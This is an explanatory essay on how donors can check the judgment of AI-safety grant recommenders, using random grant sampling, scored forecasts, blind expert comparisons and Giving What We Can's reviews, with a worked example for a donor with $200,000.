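Recommenders like to show donors their successes, so a donor can number the grants in a public list, draw ten at random and read the reasons for each. If a fifth of a large fund's grants were poor, ten random draws would have an 89% chance of including at least one of the poor ones. Reading the reasons shows the donor whether the grants fit her aims and whether the recommender noticed obvious problems. The sample is a weak test of the recommender's ability to find rare successes, because ten grants will probably include none.

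Short explanations make a recommender harder to test. In the EA Funds grant report *December 2021*, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) said it would probably write one sentence about most future grants. A donor can learn from one sentence what the money is for, but rarely why the managers preferred that use to another.

### Refusals, failures and the next $100,000

regrantorfan advises donors to ask which grants a recommender rejected, which ones failed and what the recommender learned from them, since anyone who makes grants should have some failures. A recommender who can't name one may not have checked, or may take very few risks. The donor should also ask for the weakest grant that still got funded, because extra money usually goes to projects of about that quality.

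Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) gives general reasons for turning down 612 of 654 applications, including conflicts of interest, lack of money and too little time to investigate. Other donors can infer from these reasons that some of the rejected projects may be good, but a donor testing the judgment behind the refusals needs two or three specific cases. Recommenders can leave out names to protect applicants.

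She can then ask what the next $100,000 would buy. A good answer describes particular projects, or at least kinds of project, and explains why nobody else is paying for them, rather than repeating the fund's mission. She should also ask what the recommender would like to fund but can't. regrantorfan found many of their best donations this way, through grantmakers who couldn't fund something themselves because of urgency, publicity, a conflict of interest or limits set by their own donors.

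### Forecasts that someone scores

Before paying, the donor can ask the recommender to write down what should happen if a grant works, with a date and a probability for each event. "Two AI developers will use the group's test by December 2027" is a more informative prediction than "The group will publish a report", because almost any group can publish a report.

Suppose a recommender makes 20 forecasts and gives each a 70% chance. If those probabilities are right, there is only about a 5% chance that ten or fewer of the events will happen, so a result that low is a good reason to doubt the recommender's confidence. Five forecasts are too few, since even if the probabilities are right, there is a 16% chance that two or fewer will come true. Forecasts about the same project tend to fail together, so 20 forecasts about four projects are weaker evidence than 20 about separate ones.

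### Refused applicants and a second expert

Refused applicants know things about a funder that donors don't. Saxton and Burrells surveyed both grant holders and unsuccessful applicants for the Garfield Weston Foundation, a British funder, in *Grant holder and unsuccessful applicant perception report 2023* (2023). A donor can speak to two or three refused applicants and ask factual questions, such as how long the answer took and whether the funder's questions showed that someone had read the proposal. Their opinion of the decision is less useful, because most applicants think they deserved the money. Some will want to apply again, so the donor should promise not to repeat their names.

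A donor can test a recommender's decisions by giving a second expert ten proposals, five that the recommender funded and five that the recommender refused, and asking the expert to pick the best five without knowing which were funded. Someone choosing at random would match at least four of the recommender's five about 10% of the time. A match that close suggests that both experts see real differences in quality, though they may just have learned the same prejudices. If they disagree, the donor can't tell from the result who is right, but she can ask both for their reasons.

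If the expert charges $1,000 for a day's work, this costs 0.5% of a $200,000 gift. Getting the proposals is harder, because most funds would have to break applicants' confidence to share them. Manifund publishes its proposals, but it also publishes its grants, so the expert would have to promise not to look up the results.

### Starting with a small sum

A donor with $200,000 could give $20,000 first. Within a year she would know whether reports arrive, whether the recommender answers questions and whether bad news reaches her. She would learn almost nothing about how well the recommender chooses grants, and a recommender hoping for the other $180,000 may behave better than usual. Longview's Frontier AI Fund and Lightcone Commons also expect more than $20,000.

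### Giving What We Can's reviews

Few donors will do all of this themselves. Giving What We Can began publishing reviews of charity evaluators and grantmakers in 2023. Until then, it had chosen which ones to rely on based partly on their public reputation. The first round of reviews covered the LTFF and Longview's public fund, later called the Emerging Challenges Fund.

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* describes how the researchers asked for documents, identified the questions that could change their decision, and concentrated on those questions. They spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence.

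*Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) gives the fullest account. The researchers saw Longview's internal procedures, its list of advisers, almost the full case for several of the fund's grants, and some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's past grants or investigations. For one technical grant, Longview had consulted two well-qualified outsiders and made later payments depend on the first year's results. The researchers looked for gaps in the reasoning and found no important ones. For an older grant, they checked Longview's forecasts against public information and found the grantee had done at least as well as predicted.

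The researchers also found weaknesses. Some investigations were much less thorough than others, although larger grants mostly got more attention. Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. The researchers saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly and not funded, so they could say little about its refusals. They also could not choose grants at random, because they depended on what Longview was able to share.

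The review of the LTFF praised its applicants and its basic process but called for better records of its reasoning and faster answers. Townsend thought the LTFF's procedures needed more improvement than Longview's. He found no justifiable reason to prefer either fund for a donor's next dollar, so Giving What We Can recommended both.

Those recommendations meant less than they might seem to, because they rested partly on the researchers not knowing of a clearly better option. The researchers had examined only two funds in the field. Giving What We Can did decline to rely on evaluators when a stronger rival existed, as with Animal Charity Evaluators in 2023 and the Happier Lives Institute in 2025. One donor later complained that Giving What We Can's publicity had helped lead them to assume the LTFF was comparable to GiveWell.

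### How independent was the reviewer?

Giving What We Can was not very independent of Longview's fund. It had started the fund in 2022, asked Longview to choose the grants, and written the fund's public reports. Both organisations also belonged to the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. Giving What We Can stopped handling the fund's communications in November 2023 so that it could judge the fund more impartially, but its evaluation was already well under way.

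Townsend disclosed all of this near the start. He also criticised the public reports for leaving out the case against each grant, and blamed his own organisation for much of that. His candour makes the review more believable, but Giving What We Can would still have found it awkward to conclude that a fund it had created wasn't worth supporting. The outside readers of the draft worked at Founders Pledge and Effective Giving, which also advise donors in this field.

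In a long discussion of the 2023 reviews of the Long-Term Future Fund and other evaluators, one commenter had expected a rubber stamp and was glad to be wrong. Animal Charity Evaluators welcomed the feedback but called the deadlines demanding, and wished it could have submitted material on more than three of its recommended charities. Another commenter asked why donors should follow Giving What We Can instead of specialists. One of its researchers replied that it doesn't ask donors to defer to its judgment of individual charities, because its recommendations rest on specialists' work. But Giving What We Can still chooses which specialists to rely on, so a donor who follows it is trusting that choice.

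The 2023 verdicts on both funds then went out of date. Giving What We Can's *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* and *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* covered other organisations. The 2025 report lists new reviews of both funds among the next priorities, but both funds announced their closure in 2026 before those reviews took place. By July 2026, the grants listed in Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* added up to roughly $1 million for each fund, all based on the 2023 reviews.

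*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that Giving What We Can approached eight evaluators in 2026 and that only one, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, was ready for a review. The researchers aimed to have results by December but do not appear to have published any by early that month. They plan a wider set of reviews for early 2027 and accept that they may find no fund they can rely on. Until then, Giving What We Can will have no current verdict on any AI-safety fund.

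### What donors can inspect

A donor can run only the checks that an intermediary's openness allows:

| Intermediary | Grant list | Written reasons | Refusals | Conflict notes | Fees | Past reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Public database, except private grants | Planned for representative grants | None promised | Not mentioned at launch | Not stated at launch | None; one due in early 2027 |
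| Manifund regrantors | Every grant | Every grant | Proposals are public, reasons for passing are not | Voluntary | 5% asked of large donors | Its own |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Every recommendation | Only what evaluators publish themselves | Not public | Asterisk if an evaluator disowns a grant | Closed to outside donors | Critique by one evaluator |
| Lightcone Commons | First-round report | Funders see almost all evaluations | Funders see all applications | No rule stated at launch | 5%, less for large funders | None |
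| Longview's advice and private funds | Donors only | Reports to donors | Not public | Refuses money from frontier AI companies and their leaders | None | 2023 review of its public fund |

Manifund is the most open to the general public, and Lightcone Commons is the most open to people who are ready to give. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons can limit who sees a sensitive note, but by default every funder and evaluator can see how each evaluator ranks projects. Some advisers publish more than Longview does. Founders Pledge, for instance, explains why it made five grants in the first half of 2026 to help regulators test advanced AI.

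### An engineer with $200,000 and ten hours

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has $200,000 to give, ten hours to spend, and little knowledge of AI-safety research. She is considering the Transformative AI Fund, two Manifund regrantors, Lightcone Commons and Longview.

The donor spends the first hour writing down which risks worry her most and what she would refuse to fund. She spends the next two reviewing ten randomly chosen Manifund grants, five from each of two regrantors. One makes many small grants and explains each in a line or two. The other makes a few larger grants and explains them in enough detail that she can at least follow the reasoning.

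The donor spends an hour on the Transformative AI Fund. The fund has no published record to sample, and EA Funds asks donors to judge it by its quarterly reports once they appear. She asks what the next $100,000 would buy and what the fund's leader learned from grants in earlier jobs. Her $200,000 equals about a fifth of the fund's seed money, so she can expect a proper answer.

She spends another hour with Longview and asks to see one grant report, including the case against the grant, and one project that Longview turned down. She has enough money to qualify for its recommendations, but Longview has rarely considered grants below $200,000, so she might fund only a single project. Its Frontier AI Fund would spread the risk, but she would no longer choose the grants.

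She spends the remaining five hours on Lightcone Commons. She has an introductory call, reads the notes of two evaluators who disagree, watches their debate if it was recorded, and looks at some applications that both ranked low. The software shows her where her money would go before she commits any. Oliver Habryka suggests ten hours for someone who doesn't already trust an evaluator, but even in five she can see more refusals and more criticism here than anywhere else.

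A project may be missing from an evaluator's recommendations for reasons other than its quality. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that by default he will leave out anything beyond his main interests. He had felt short of time at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, even though he sometimes spent several times the expected 30 hours.

She could reasonably give $100,000 through the two Lightcone evaluators, including about $4,800 in fees, and $25,000 to the regrantor whose reasons she could follow. She could put the other $75,000 in a donor-advised fund until the summer of 2027, when the Transformative AI Fund should have a track record and perhaps an outside review. If grants made then do 10% less good per dollar than grants made now, waiting is worthwhile only if her choice of grants improves by more than about 11%. She should also set a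 firm date for granting the money, because money in these accounts is easy to forget.

### When the engineer's circumstances differ

If she expects dangerous AI systems within two years, she has little reason to hold back $75,000. She might give more to regrantors, who can get money to a project within a week. If she cares most about whether AI systems can suffer, the Transformative AI Fund is a poor match, since it expects to make only a small minority of its grants on that subject. If she thinks established organisations do the most good, she disagrees with the fund's main argument, and EA Funds itself calls that disagreement a possible reason not to donate.

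A donor who wants to hide her own name can give anonymously through a donor-advised fund. Lightcone's first list of funders included two anonymous donors, though she should ask which participants would know who she is. According to regrantorfan, staff are easier to judge when they don't know they are talking to a major donor, and an anonymous donor can go public later but can't then become anonymous again. If her grantees need privacy, Manifund won't work, because it publishes every grant. Longview suits those projects better, but she would have fewer outside opinions to check its advice against.

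If she instead has a friend who does safety research, she could bring the friend to Lightcone Commons as her evaluator and decide in two or three hours. On the full $200,000, the friend would earn about $3,800, or roughly $85 an hour for the about 45 hours that Lightcone Commons expects new evaluators to spend. But regrantorfan warns that donors too easily accept a friend's advice on giving when they would check the same friend's advice on a car. The friend may be more useful as the blind second judge for a day. The engineer would then get an expert opinion without relying entirely on someone whose advice she would find hard to reject.

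### Judging experts without being one

The engineer needs experts because she can't judge a research proposal herself, so she will also struggle to tell which expert is right about it. If she hires someone to assess the experts, she will have the same trouble judging that person. Townsend could follow Longview's argument for the technical grant, but for most of its key premises he had to "defer to LV and its advisors".

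Watching rivals question each other helps a donor, because a rival has the knowledge and motive to find mistakes. Even a newcomer can often notice when someone avoids a question. But a fluent speaker can win a debate while being wrong, and rivals won't expose an error they share. Two of the first seven evaluators that Lightcone Commons named were Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of a research institute, and Nate Soares, its president. A debate between them would probably test fewer assumptions than one between either of them and someone who thinks the institute is mistaken. The platform doesn't require evaluators to debate.

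Anyone can score a forecast once its date has passed, even without knowing the field. But forecasts take years to resolve, and the most important result, a lower chance of catastrophe, may never be measurable. Someone who predicts hiring and publications well may still be poor at judging which research matters.

A donor can also check whether a recommender uses consistent assumptions across its evaluations. Giving What We Can did this in 2025 with the Happier Lives Institute, which recommends charities by how much they improve people's wellbeing. When the researchers applied assumptions from one of the institute's newer evaluations to its older evaluation of a malaria charity, the charity looked about as good as the institute's top choices. The researchers could make this comparison without deciding whether the assumptions were correct. The institute agreed that it should resolve the inconsistencies,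 but thought the evidence was too weak to conclude that the malaria charity does that much for wellbeing.

A donor could look for inconsistencies in an evaluator's notes. If the evaluator marks one group down because another funder will probably pay for it, the donor can check whether he applied the same rule to his favourites. This catches carelessness and favouritism, but a consistent evaluator can still start from false premises. If donors reward only arguments they can follow, recommenders may also drop good projects that are hard to explain.

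A donor can test a recommender more reliably on proposals close to her own work. An engineer who builds AI systems can probably tell whether a plan for testing them is technically sound, and can compare her view with the recommender's. If he makes basic mistakes, she should trust him less on subjects she can't check. But he may judge the plan well and still know very little about lobbying.
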